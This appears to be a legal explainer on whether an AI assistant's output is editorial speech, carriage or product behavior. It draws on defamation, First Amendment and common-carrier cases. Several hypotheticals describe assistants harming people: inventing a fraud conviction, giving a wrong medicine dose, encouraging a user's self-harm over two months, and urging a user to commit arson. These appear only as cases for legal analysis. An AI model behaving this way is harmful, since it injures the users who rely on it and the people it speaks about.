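# Are AI assistant outputs editorial speech, carriage or product behavior?

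## How an assistant's answer is made, and what the law might call it

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are two widely used examples. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical system that produces text one small piece at a time. The text that an assistant returns to a user is its *output*. The *developer* is the company that trains the model or offers the assistant. Sometimes one company trains the model and another offers the assistant, and then the difference between them can matter a good deal.

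An assistant's output sometimes injures people, for example by accusing an innocent man of a crime or telling a parent the wrong dose of a medicine. A court then has to fit the text into law developed for newspapers, telephone lines and machinery. It could treat the output as editorial speech, which is the choosing, arranging or composing of what an audience receives. It could treat the output as carriage, meaning material that the developer transports for others. (A common carrier, such as a telephone company, must serve everyone on equal terms and is largely not liable for what it carries.) Or it could treat the output as product behavior, meaning the performance of a manufactured thing, and ask whether the product is defective. Each label brings a different duty to prevent harm. The law discussed below is mainly American, with German and European Union law included where they decide a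 question differently.

### From training text to answer

Suppose a homeowner asks an assistant whether a local roofer is honest, and it falsely answers that a court convicted him of defrauding his customers. Many people contributed to that answer, most of them long before the homeowner asked the question.

The process begins with pretraining. The developer runs text through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. OpenAI trained one recent model on more than 10 trillion tokens, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The text included Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages that OpenAI's own crawler had gathered since about 2013, material from partner companies, users' conversations with products such as ChatGPT where their settings allowed it, and synthetic text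 from earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI filtered all this for quality and safety and tried to reduce the personal information in it. The people who wrote the pages had no idea what answer the model would later give. OpenAI chose the sources, but nobody could read that much text, and the roofer may appear in a handful of the pages or in none.

A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives. Fine-tuning turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says the company engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection", among other things. A worker compares possible answers and picks the better one, and further training makes answers of that sort more probable. These workers influence how blunt or cautious the assistant is. They can foresee the types of answer it will give, but can hardly foresee a particular answer.

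The developer's behavior rules, its written statement of how the assistant should act, partly determine what counts as a better answer. Anthropic calls its rules a constitution and uses them directly in training to make synthetic examples and rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). Fixed "root" rules come first, followed by OpenAI's other rules, the instructions of the company that builds a service on the model, the user's instructions, and finally defaults that context alone can override.

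In the same document, OpenAI lists "execution errors" among the known risks of its models, giving as examples wrong medication dosages and inaccurate, damaging information about a person. It adds that its models do not yet fully follow the rules. Anthropic makes a similar admission about its own model in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026). Neither company could have predicted the sentence about the roofer, but OpenAI had described that kind of sentence in writing. A lawyer for the roofer would quote the passage to show that the harm was foreseeable, while OpenAI's lawyer could quote it as evidence that the company was looking for its own mistakes.

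The next contributor may be a different company, such as a hardware chain that rents access to a model and puts its own assistant on its website. This report calls such a customer the *deploying company*; OpenAI calls it a "developer" and Anthropic calls it an "operator." The deploying company writes a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question and that the user usually never sees. The system prompt can change the output a great deal. Anthropic simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm with Claude Fable 5.1 and counted how often the model behaved appropriately throughout. The rate was 60 percent (plus or minus 14 points) with no system prompt and 94 percent (plus or minus 7) with the default prompt of Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. A language model played the users, so the figures are a rough guide to real conversations,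 but the gap is too wide for the margins of error to explain.

A system prompt can also make an output worse. In another of Anthropic's tests, the same model was more willing than most recent Claude models to contradict its own stated beliefs when a system prompt steered it that way, for example by writing that the moon landing was faked. OpenAI promises in *Our approach to the Model Spec* never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but that promise does not bind a hardware chain that writes its own system prompt.

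The deploying company knows its customers better than the model's maker does and can foresee what they will ask, but it knows much less about how the model will respond. Prompts also change. In June 2026 Anthropic changed the default prompt for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, so that the assistant would decline to give doses for illegal drugs, even to a user who framed the request as harm reduction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model notes that prompts and filters vary between products and change on a different schedule from the model. According to an article in Lawfare, a legal and policy publication, Anthropic shares its prompts and other laboratories keep theirs private. Anyone who sues over an answer may therefore have to find out first which instructions were in force when it was given.

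The homeowner then types a prompt, which supplies the subject and often a slant. "Is he honest?" invites a different continuation from "What was he convicted of?", which falsely presumes a conviction. (OpenAI revised its rules on false or unsupported premises in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).) Earlier turns of the conversation, including the assistant's own replies, are also input, so a tone set on the first evening can persist on the thirtieth. If a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software shortens it, favoring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was dropped.

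Many assistants can also look things up. The Model Spec describes how this works. The model generates a message addressed to a tool, such as a program that fetches web pages. The tool's response goes into the conversation as a new message, and the model runs again with that message included. This adds another author, the person who wrote the page, who knows what it alleges about the roofer but has no say in whether an assistant will pick it up. The developer built the system that picks pages but has probably never seen this one.

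Now the model can produce the answer. From all the text so far (system prompt, question, retrieved pages) it calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The software draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(answer) = P(token 1 | context) × P(token 2 | context, token 1) × P(token 3 | context, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Engineers call the drawing of tokens sampling. If a model gives "dismissed" a probability of 0.30 and "convicted" 0.02 after the words "In 2019 a court" (the numbers are invented), about one answer in fifty will continue with "convicted". Every later token then depends on that word, which makes "him of fraud" a natural continuation. Two homeowners who ask the same question can therefore get different answers, only one of which is libelous.

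Nobody can foresee which sampled answer will be wrong, but developers do measure the overall error rate. Anthropic asked the Fable 5.1 model factual questions on 41 topics, without web access, and graded each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention. The model abstained less often than its predecessor, so it gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. A developer that releases such a model knows that some share of its confident statements will be false, much as a carmaker knows that some share of its brakes will fail.

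The last components are the safety filters, which are separate programs that monitor the conversation. Anthropic says that when one of its filters triggers, either a less capable model takes over or the conversation ends. The filters it added for Claude Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work on building frontier AI, so they would not stop a false remark about a roofer.

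Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families who are suing chatbot makers, calls the technology "purely a process of statistical correlation" in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025). That is a fair description of sampling, but it describes the rest of the process poorly, because people chose the sources, ranked the answers and wrote the rules and the prompts. Most of the legal difficulty arises because these people shaped the answer, yet none of them composed the sentence about the roofer or read it before the homeowner did.

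### Selecting and writing

An assistant's output mixes its own words with other people's more thoroughly than a newspaper, in which a careful reader can tell the articles from readers' letters. The assistant may quote a web page word for word and link to it, summarize the page, or blend five pages into a paragraph that matches none of them. It may also use no page at all and generate sentences from patterns the model learned in training, in which case the statement about the roofer may exist nowhere else.

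When an assistant quotes or links to a page, it selects material that someone else made. OpenAI's partnerships can include the right to display a partner's content to users, which is a familiar commercial form of selection. An assistant can also generate text that no outside author supplied, although millions of outside authors shaped the probabilities behind it. A summary falls somewhere between selection and generation. A faithful summary adds little to what the page alleges, but one that turns "a customer accused him of fraud" into "he committed fraud" adds the damaging claim. One paragraph of output can contain all of these, so a court may need to assess it sentence by sentence.

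### Publisher, distributor, carrier

Defamation law gives a remedy for false statements of fact that harm a person's reputation. Long before the internet, American courts used it to assign different levels of liability to those who pass on other people's words.

A business's liability for defamation rises with its control over the words. Publishers, such as newspapers and book publishers, face the most liability. A newspaper that prints someone else's false accusation is liable for it much as if its own reporter had made it, because its editors read the text and could have left it out. Distributors, such as bookshops, newsstands and libraries, face less. A bookseller cannot read every book it stocks, so a distributor becomes liable only once it knows, or should know, that a particular item is defamatory. Carriers face the least. A telephone company does not choose its callers or vet what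 they say, and it is almost never liable for slander spoken over its lines.

Early online services did not fit the ladder well. Cistulli's *Generative AI Meets Section 230* contrasts two New York cases. In 1991 a federal court declined to hold CompuServe liable as the publisher of defamatory content on its service. In 1995 a state court found its rival Prodigy liable because Prodigy moderated what users posted. Moderating message boards thus exposed a company to more legal risk than leaving them alone. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by another. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that it is now disputed whether an assistant's output is information from "another."

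An assistant that links to a defamatory page looks rather like a bookshop. Its developer has no notice of the falsehood until the roofer writes to complain. The comparison fits much less well when the model generated the sentence itself, because a bookshop sells books that other people wrote.

### The legal terms, and the three categories side by side

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. The injured person has to show what a careful company would have done, that this company did less, and that this failure caused the injury. Under strict liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm that its defective product causes, even if nobody was careless. One kind of defect is a design defect, which is a fault in the design of the whole product line. Plaintiffs often prove one by pointing to a safer, reasonable alternative design.

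Public figures who sue for defamation face a heavier burden. They must prove actual malice, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court drew this rule from the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, so the amendment can limit private lawsuits as well as statutes.

When a statute restricts speech, judges test it at one of several levels of scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, which usually applies to laws that single out speech for its content, the government must show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to that interest, and the government usually loses. Under intermediate scrutiny, it must show an important interest and a law that does not burden much more speech than necessary. If a rule does not restrict speech at all, the government normally needs only a rational reason for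 it. Whether an assistant's output counts as speech can therefore affect whether a law regulating it survives.

Many of the rulings on chatbots are on motions to dismiss, which are early requests to end a case. The judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true when deciding the motion, so a plaintiff who survives it can continue the case but has not yet proved anything. Summary judgment comes later, after the parties have gathered evidence, and ends a case if no real dispute of fact is left for a jury.

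| Category | Who is responsible | What fault must be shown | What defense is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial speech | The developer, as speaker or publisher | In defamation, at least negligence toward a private person and actual malice toward a public figure | The First Amendment; that the statement was true, or was opinion; lack of fault |
| Carriage | Whoever supplied the material: the author of a web page, or the user | Against a distributor, that it knew or should have known; against a true carrier, almost nothing suffices | That the words were someone else's; Section 230, if it applies |
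| Product behavior | The company that made the assistant, and possibly the one that deployed it | Under strict liability, a defect that caused the harm; under negligence, lack of reasonable care | That the design was reasonably safe, the warnings adequate or the misuse unforeseeable; that the claim really attacks speech |

Actual cases do not fit neatly into these rows. *The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026) contrasts two American lawsuits that come up often in this field. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a fourteen-year-old who had killed himself after months of exchanges with a companion chatbot sued its maker. The judge allowed the design-defect claims to proceed past a motion to dismiss and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. The case settled in January 2026 with that question open. In *Walters v. OpenAI*,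 a radio host sued because ChatGPT had named him as an embezzler. The court applied ordinary defamation rules, as it would have for a publisher, and granted OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025. Neither court said it was choosing one category and ruling out the others, and a court does not logically have to, because the categories can overlap. A video game, for example, is both a product and a work of expression.

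Dobson Santiago sorts the lawsuits by whether a chatbot allegedly harmed someone it spoke to, as in *Garcia*, or someone it spoke about, as in *Walters*. This division is useful because defamation law protects the person spoken about, while product law mostly covers physical injury and property damage.

### Four sample outputs

We can test each category on the same four hypothetical outputs. Two are statements an assistant makes about a person, and two are statements it makes to a person.

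1. *The fraud accusation.* A homeowner asks about a roofer, a private person with a small business. The assistant answers that a court convicted him of defrauding customers. No such case exists, no web page mentions one, and the model generated the statement unaided.
2. *The wrong dose.* A parent asks how much of a common fever medicine to give a small child. Reliable sources agree on the amount. The assistant states a dose several times too high, the parent follows it, and the child falls ill.
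3. *The long conversation.* A distressed user talks to an assistant most nights for two months. The assistant comes to agree that nothing will improve and that asking for help would be pointless, and it encourages the user's thoughts of self-harm. Many of the messages, read singly, would alarm nobody.
4. *The repeated claim.* A homeowner asks about the same roofer, and this time the assistant searches the web. It finds a local news page which wrongly reports that a court convicted him of fraud, summarizes the page accurately and links to it.

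The fraud accusation and the repeated claim could be worded identically. The roofer loses the same customers either way, and he may be unable to tell from the sentence alone whether a journalist or a model made the error first.

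## The case for editorial speech

On the editorial view, an assistant's output is protected speech, like a newspaper or book, and government attempts to control it must satisfy the First Amendment. Supporters offer two independent arguments. The first is that developers decide what an assistant will and won't say, much as an editor decides what a paper will print. The second is that users have a right to receive information, even from a source that has no rights of its own. Neither argument has won general agreement. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, describes scholars as split even over the users' rights.

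### Newspapers, parades and news feeds

The developer's argument rests on a line of Supreme Court decisions about editors. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court struck down a Florida right-of-reply law, which required newspapers that attacked a political candidate's record to print the candidate's answer. The justices reasoned that choosing what goes into a paper is the editors' job, and that a state takes over that job when it makes them print something they would have left out. The justices had some sympathy for the complaint that a few media empires could manipulate public opinion, but they thought government control of the contents would be worse.

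*Hurley* (1995) extended the principle beyond the press. Massachusetts had tried to make the organizers of Boston's St. Patrick's Day parade admit a gay and lesbian group marching with a message of pride. The Court ruled unanimously for the organizers, even though they let in nearly everyone, they had not written the other marchers' messages, and the parade had no clear theme. This may be the most useful case for a developer, since an assistant's output also covers every subject, draws on other people's material and has no single message.

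This argument has sometimes failed in court. A shopping mall had to let people hand out leaflets (*PruneYard*, 1980), and law schools had to host military recruiters (*Rumsfeld v. FAIR*, 2006), because neither the mall's owner nor the schools were expressing anything by providing the space. To win, a business must be expressing itself in the activity that the law regulates. A law school expresses itself in its classes, but the Court found that it does not do so in its job interviews.

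In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court applied these precedents to software. Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 that limited the power of large social media companies to remove or demote users' posts. Facebook and YouTube publish standards that describe what they disfavor, such as hate speech and medical misinformation, and write algorithms to enforce them. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, called the resulting feeds expressive products because the companies' choices give them their character, even though other people write the posts. The Court found it irrelevant that the companies let most posts through, or that nobody mistakes a given post for the company's own opinion. Texas said it wanted a better balance of views. Kagan wrote that a state may not pursue that goal by changing a private speaker's mix of speech, so the Texas law would probably fail even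 under intermediate scrutiny.

*Moody* supports the case for editorial speech less firmly than its language suggests. The Court vacated both lower-court rulings on procedural grounds, because nobody had worked out everything the two laws covered, and Justice Samuel Alito called the rest of the majority's discussion nonbinding. Kagan confined that discussion to the companies' main feeds and suggested that direct messaging might come out differently. In a footnote, she set aside feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behavior and not to the company's own standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring, wondered whether some uses of AI involve any human editorial choice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center had urged the Court not to label ordinary business practices as speech, and its *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* welcomed the ruling as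 narrow.

Most lawsuits over assistants also seek something different from what Florida and Texas wanted, which was to make companies carry messages they had rejected. The editorial argument would probably defeat a statute that required assistants to give both sides of every political question, because it would closely resemble those states' laws. But the parent in the wrong-dose example wants compensation for an injury, and *Tornillo* left newspapers as liable for libel as they had been before.

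### Search rankings

Search engines brought the argument closer to AI, because software ranks the pages. A company called Search King sued Google for lowering its position in search results. Search King sold advertising space on highly ranked sites, which Google thought undermined the integrity of its rankings. According to Samson, in *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc*, a federal court in Oklahoma refused in January 2003 to make Google restore the old position. The judge called a page's rank an opinion about its significance, which nobody could prove false, and held to this even though Google conceded that it had departed from its usual formula to mark Search King down. The final order that May described the rankings as "constitutionally protected opinions", as *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results* recounts. (Google commissioned that 2012 white paper from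 Donald Falk and the First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh.)

Critics objected at once. *No Injunction for SearchKing* (2003), a blog post from CITP, a Princeton technology policy center, pointed out that an algorithm generated the rankings, so they did not directly reflect any person's judgment. A commenter who claimed to be Search King's lawyer added that Google had patented its method and presented it as objective, and asked how anyone could invent an opinion.

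New York residents who wrote in favor of democracy in China sued the Chinese search company Baidu for $16 million, alleging that it deliberately blocked their work from its results in the United States. District judge Jesse Furman (2014) dismissed the suit in *Zhang et al v. Baidu.Com Inc. et al*. He reasoned that the people who write ranking algorithms build in their own judgments about what users will find helpful, much as a newspaper editor picks wire-service stories. He rejected the plaintiffs' argument that the First Amendment did not apply to a private suit, because a court that awards damages for speech uses the government's power to punish it. This matters for assistants because many of the people challenging their output are private plaintiffs.

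Furman saw "a strong argument" that search results are immune from most regulation and civil liability, but he did not need to adopt it because the plaintiffs themselves accused Baidu of choosing results that disfavored their politics. He left open whether antitrust law could apply to search engines, and whether one could be liable for false statements about its results. In 2016, another federal court let a case against Google continue because the plaintiff alleged that Google's motive was anti-competitive rather than editorial. Techdirt's *Court Says Google Doesn't Have A First Amendment Right* (2016) criticized that distinction. Google won the case on First Amendment grounds the following year.

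The plaintiffs in *Search King* and *Zhang* complained about deliberate decisions. Google lowered one company's ranking, and Baidu, according to the plaintiffs, designed its software to leave out Tiananmen Square. These rulings would help a developer that trains its assistant to avoid a subject. They would help less with the fraud accusation, because nobody at the company decided to make it.

### Behavior rules as an editorial policy

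Developers make deliberate choices about content and publish many of them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists rules from an earlier version of the Model Spec, some of which could come from a newspaper's standards manual. The model should assume an objective point of view, present perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion, and not lie. It should also avoid hateful content about protected groups and not contribute to violent extremism, rules that are close to the standards Kagan treated as editorial choices in *Moody*. OpenAI also revises its policies, as editors do. Its August 2026 update clarified how the assistant should relate to teenagers and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits."

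Advocacy groups developed the comparison in briefs for the developer's side in *Garcia*. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2025) relied on *Hurley*, where the choice of marchers changed what the Boston parade expressed. FIRE argued that the choice of training text and feedback likewise changes what a model produces, and that this indicates the output is expressive. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which filed jointly with the Center for Democracy and Technology, gave an example. A company can have its raters reward answers that accept the scientific consensus on climate change and mark down answers that deny it, or do the reverse. Either way, people at the company have taken a position, and the assistant's later answers will tend to reflect it.

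Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, liken a model to a newspaper whose owner hires reporters and sets up procedures in the hope of reliable coverage. They see no reason why the law should treat selecting data and fine-tuning a model differently from the owner's choices. But they worry that this argument "may prove too much," because a company's hiring and budget decisions also affect what it says, and presumably the First Amendment does not protect all of those. They are even less sure about output that nobody at the company could have predicted. They cite the legal scholar Dan Burk, who compares AI text to the sound people hear in a seashell, which may mean something to the listener although nobody made it to mean anything. They reply that developers design models to produce text that people will understand, and train them to favor some kinds of content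 over others. They still call the developer's rights a hard question.

The newspaper comparison is weakest where users can override the rules, which is true of most of the guidelines according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In the version listed above, users could change the rule about an objective point of view, but newspaper subscribers cannot change a paper's standard of objectivity. An answer shaped by the user's instructions starts to resemble the feeds in Kagan's footnote, which give people what they appear to want. The fixed rules are better evidence of an editorial policy because they apply whatever the user asks for.

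Errors also make it harder to treat outputs as editorial speech. An assistant that invents a fraud conviction breaks the developer's rules, so it is odd to call the invention an exercise of editorial policy. Supporters can answer that newspapers make mistakes too. The advertisement in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the case that created the actual-malice rule, contained several factual errors, and the Court still treated it as speech. On this view, a mistake bears on whether the publisher was at fault. This answer works if the output was speech to begin with, but it can't establish that, since products that aren't speech also malfunction.

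### The user's right to receive

The second argument relies on the listener's right, a person's own First Amendment interest in receiving speech, so it does not require an editor. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office for any "communist political propaganda" that arrived for them from abroad. The Court did so because the law burdened the Americans who wanted to read their mail. The senders included foreign governments, which may have had no First Amendment rights.

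*Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976) extended the reasoning to advertising. Virginia had banned pharmacists from advertising the prices of prescription drugs, and consumers challenged the ban. The pharmacists' motive for advertising was commercial. *The Listener's First Amendment* explains that the decision rested on the interests of the customers, who might care more about the price of medicine than about the most urgent political debate of the day.

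Volokh and colleagues think the strongest argument for protecting AI output rests on the rights of users. They note that courts periodically say the dead have no constitutional rights, yet a government that banned Aristotle would still violate the rights of his readers. Similarly, they argue, a state law restricting AI output about abortion or climate change, or output critical of the government, would keep users from hearing arguments they might find persuasive, whether or not the model or its maker has any rights. Users also have a right to speak, and many of them draft their writing with an assistant. Appeals courts have protected people who film the police because a recording can become part of what the person later says, and Volokh and colleagues would protect AI tools for the same reason.

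Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, calls the search for a human speaker a "misguided side quest." The Supreme Court protected violent video games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), he notes, even though the player's own actions help determine what happens on the screen. In his view, expression must be communicative, but a human doesn't have to produce it at the moment of utterance. If the government restricts the answer to a patient's question about a diagnosis or a tenant's question about her legal rights, he argues, it injures the person who asked.

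In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues mainly from distrust of government. He reports that 60 percent of Americans use AI to find information, and warns that without constitutional protection, a state could order assistants to avoid discussing immigration enforcement or the horrors of slavery. He advises readers who favor regulation to imagine their political enemies in charge of it. He gives the label "product" little weight because a book is a product too. He notes that readers can accept this part of the argument without sharing his view of AI companies' rights.

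*Lamont* may support the listener argument less than it appears to. Foreign propagandists may have had no rights to assert in an American court, but they were people who had written something and meant it. The case therefore shows that speech can be protected when the speaker has no rights, but not that there can be speech without a speaker. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls the listener argument perhaps the most compelling one available, but maintains that speech still requires intention, since hearing a tree fall in a forest does not make the crash speech. Dobson Santiago, in *The Listener's First Amendment*, would ask only whether what reached the user carried meaning. *Lamont* is consistent with either view, though Dobson Santiago's test is easier to apply because a judge can read the output but can't inspect an intention that may not exist.

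*The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) cites the legal scholar Amanda Peters, who argues that AI may look like an editor without advancing the values that led courts to protect editors. This is a serious objection to the developer's claim but a weaker one to the user's. The values Lyons relies on include the public's interest in being well informed and the reader's freedom to form beliefs, which a reader can exercise on text from any source.

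### What protection would allow

If courts accepted either argument, a law that singled out output for its content would ordinarily face strict scrutiny. A law restricting what assistants produce about abortion, an example from Volokh and colleagues, would almost certainly be struck down. Milder rules would be more likely to survive. Volokh and colleagues think some disclosure requirements might, since more information serves the listener. EFF accepts that governments can regulate chatbots and address their harms, as long as the rules are tailored to those harms.

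Injured people could still sue on several grounds. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, says AI output remains subject to the existing exceptions to free speech, including defamation. The roofer could therefore sue over the fraud accusation, and perhaps over the repeated claim, if he could prove the required fault. FIRE argues that because defamation requires a false statement, anyone who denies that output is speech must also deny that it can defame. This argument is not conclusive, because a judge could treat a sentence as a statement under libel law without deciding whether the Constitution protects it. Fraud is also unprotected, so a company that used an assistant to cheat its customers would have no First Amendment defense.

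The exception for incitement is much narrower. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. The long conversation would probably not count as incitement, because it unfolded over two months, self-harm is generally not a crime, and nobody at the developer was trying to cause it.

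Courts can more easily impose liability for deliberate help with a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the families of three murder victims sued the publisher of *Hit Man*, a contract-killing manual that the murderer had followed. For purposes of its motion, the publisher conceded that it had intended to assist criminals and knew that some would use the book. A federal appeals court held that on those facts the First Amendment did not bar a claim for aiding and abetting. A developer that marketed an assistant for planning murders would be in much the same position. If a general-purpose assistant gave a killer the same instructions, its developer could distinguish the case, because the ruling relied heavily on the publisher's conceded intent.

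*Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) required no such intent. A Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers chased him on the freeway, and one of them forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a negligence verdict against the station, reasoning that the danger was foreseeable and that the First Amendment did not excuse a physical injury merely because words had caused it.

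*Weirum* is therefore the most promising of these precedents for the family of the user in the long conversation, because the assistant addressed him directly and encouraged him toward harm. But later courts have read it narrowly. In *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), one of the cases FIRE cites, an assault victim sued over a television film that her attackers allegedly imitated. A California appeals court ruled for the network and treated *Weirum* as a case about a station that urged its listeners to do something dangerous. FIRE also cites a ruling that protected a broadcaster from liability for a boy's violent crimes, and one in which a judge feared that record companies would sell only "the most bland, least controversial music."

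The wrong dose is a harder case for the editorial view. The answer is neither defamation nor incitement, and it resembles the factual material that Furman, quoting Volokh and Falk, listed as examples of protected content, such as recipes and the information in a mushroom encyclopedia. If courts extended FIRE's line of cases to the answer, the parent of the sick child might have no legal remedy even though the assistant got a simple fact wrong.

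### Incitement that nobody intends

*Brandenburg* is hard to apply to machines because it requires the speaker to direct the words to producing lawless action, which courts understand as a requirement of intent. Suppose an assistant urges an angry user to burn down a neighbor's house that night, and he does. A human friend who sent the same messages could go to prison. But the model, as far as anyone can tell, has no intentions, and its developer never wanted a fire. So a rule meant to protect political speakers might leave no one liable for incitement. Scholars have noticed the wider problem that AI systems seem to lack intentions. Grimmelmann's *AI and Defamation* lists an article by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin whose title describes AI systems as "risky agents without intentions."

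Supporters of protection can reply that the law should look for intent in the people who develop or use the assistant. A user who has an assistant draft a call to riot and then reads it to a crowd is an ordinary inciter. A developer who trains a model to provoke violence has the necessary purpose, and so might one who learns that its assistant does this and leaves it unchanged because they welcome the results. This reply covers deliberate misuse but not the arson case, where everyone at the company would have been horrified.

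For accidents like that one, the better reply is that incitement was never the only basis for a claim. Defamation of a private person requires only negligence, and so did *Weirum*. *Brandenburg* requires intent so that speakers don't stay silent for fear that a jury will misread them, a fear models don't have. If protection rests only on the listener's interests, a court has less reason to import a rule about the speaker's state of mind and could instead ask whether the developer took reasonable care. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) rejects categorical immunity for AI and advises courts to consider the design incentives their rulings create.

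FIRE would object that developers fear liability even if models don't. A company facing negligence suits over any sentence would make its assistant bland, and users would lose information they had a right to receive. This harm is real, but it bears on how strict the standard of care should be. It doesn't justify having no standard when an assistant tells a man to commit arson.

### A right that covers every talking product

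A listener's right could also expand without limit. Cars, thermostats and medical devices increasingly produce sentences that people hear or read. If having a listener were enough to trigger heightened scrutiny, much of consumer protection law would become vulnerable. The legal scholar Genevieve Lakier calls this the First Amendment's "Lochner problem", after a 1905 decision in which the Supreme Court used freedom of contract to strike down a limit on bakers' working hours. Dobson Santiago, who discusses her argument, gives the modern example of *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Court treated the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions as speech and struck down a state privacy law.

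*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) warns that the consequences for lawmaking and for humanity "could be dire" if output is protected, because lawmakers are already proposing safety rules for the next generation of models. A ban on output that explains how to make a pathogen, for instance, looks like a rule about content. Such a ban could still survive under the editorial view, since preventing mass death is about as compelling an interest as a government can have. But the state would have to defend each rule in court and show that it was closely fitted to the danger, which is difficult when the danger is new and the evidence is limited.

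Dobson Santiago proposes a limit that separates what a system communicates from how it works. The First Amendment would cover ideas and information that reach a human audience, but not functional design. A parent could then sue a company for releasing a chatbot to minors without checking their ages, since the court would not be punishing an idea. Claims about the content itself would still proceed under the usual rules on falsity and fault, because First Amendment coverage does not confer immunity.

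Volokh and colleagues suggest that courts could treat output closely tied to personalized advertising as commercial speech, which receives less protection. This would help when an assistant recommends a sponsor's medicine, but most answers about medicine have no sponsor.

The line between design and content is clear when the alleged defect is a missing age check, but much harder to draw when a company builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with intimate, manipulative language. The alleged defect is then what the chatbot says, as Dobson Santiago concedes, and a rule against that design comes close to restricting speech.

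## The case for carriage, and the broadcasting compromise

Treating outputs as editorial speech would protect a developer's freedom to refuse, and supporters of carriage worry about how a few large companies could use that freedom. If most people relied on two or three assistants for answers, their developers could quietly decide which subjects get an answer, and a user who was refused might have nowhere comparable to go. Carriage would apply the law's oldest remedy for that kind of power, which is to require the business to serve everyone.

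### What a carrier gives and gets

A common carrier must serve everyone, and in return it is almost immune from liability for what it carries. It would be unfair to make a telephone company pay for slander that it had no right to block. In *Anderson v. New York Telephone* (1974), a man used leased telephone equipment to play callers a recording that accused a bishop of sexual misconduct. New York's highest court held that the telephone company had not published the accusations and was not liable for them.

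Carriers are liable for damage to the cargo itself. In the first reported case, from 1348, a ferryman overloaded his boat, drowning a customer's mare. According to *Off the Rails*, Ray's history of the doctrine, the common law came to hold carriers and innkeepers to a strict duty of care because they could so easily exploit travelers and shippers. A carrier that ruins a shipment pays for it, but doesn't pay for the harm that an intact shipment does on arrival. By the same logic, a telegraph company that faithfully transmitted a doctor's dangerous instructions would be excused, while one that turned "5" into "50" might be liable for the mistake. The assistant in the wrong-dose example did neither, because no doctor had sent a number for it to deliver or garble.

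Ray also points out that courts can enforce a carrier's duty to serve without a statute, because anyone wrongly turned away can sue. If a court declared assistants to be common carriers, every user who met a refusal would have a possible claim, which would be expensive for developers. A developer would have to defend the assistant's behavior rules as reasonable conditions of service, much as a railroad might defend putting a drunk passenger off the train.

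### Justice Thomas and the platform laws

The modern argument for carriage draws heavily on a case about Twitter. People whom President Trump had blocked from his account sued him, but by the time the Supreme Court acted on *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute* in 2021, Trump had left office and Twitter had banned him. The Court dismissed the case as moot. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed but wrote separately about the imbalance of power between Trump and Twitter. He observed that Trump had stopped several people from interacting with his messages, whereas Twitter had stopped everyone on the service from doing so, as Reid (2024) recounts in *Uncommon Carriage*.

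Thomas called such concentrated private control of speech unprecedented. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Justice Thomas on Controlling the Tech Giants* quotes his suggestion that part of the solution might lie in "doctrines that limit the right of a private company to exclude." He argued that platforms resemble carriers because they move information between users and offer their services to the public, and that the resemblance is closer when a platform dominates its market. To the objection that users can go elsewhere, he replied that the alternatives must be comparable, noting that a traveler could always swim the river instead of paying the bridge toll. He also noted that Congress had given platforms immunity for users' content without requiring nondiscrimination in return, as the law does of carriers.

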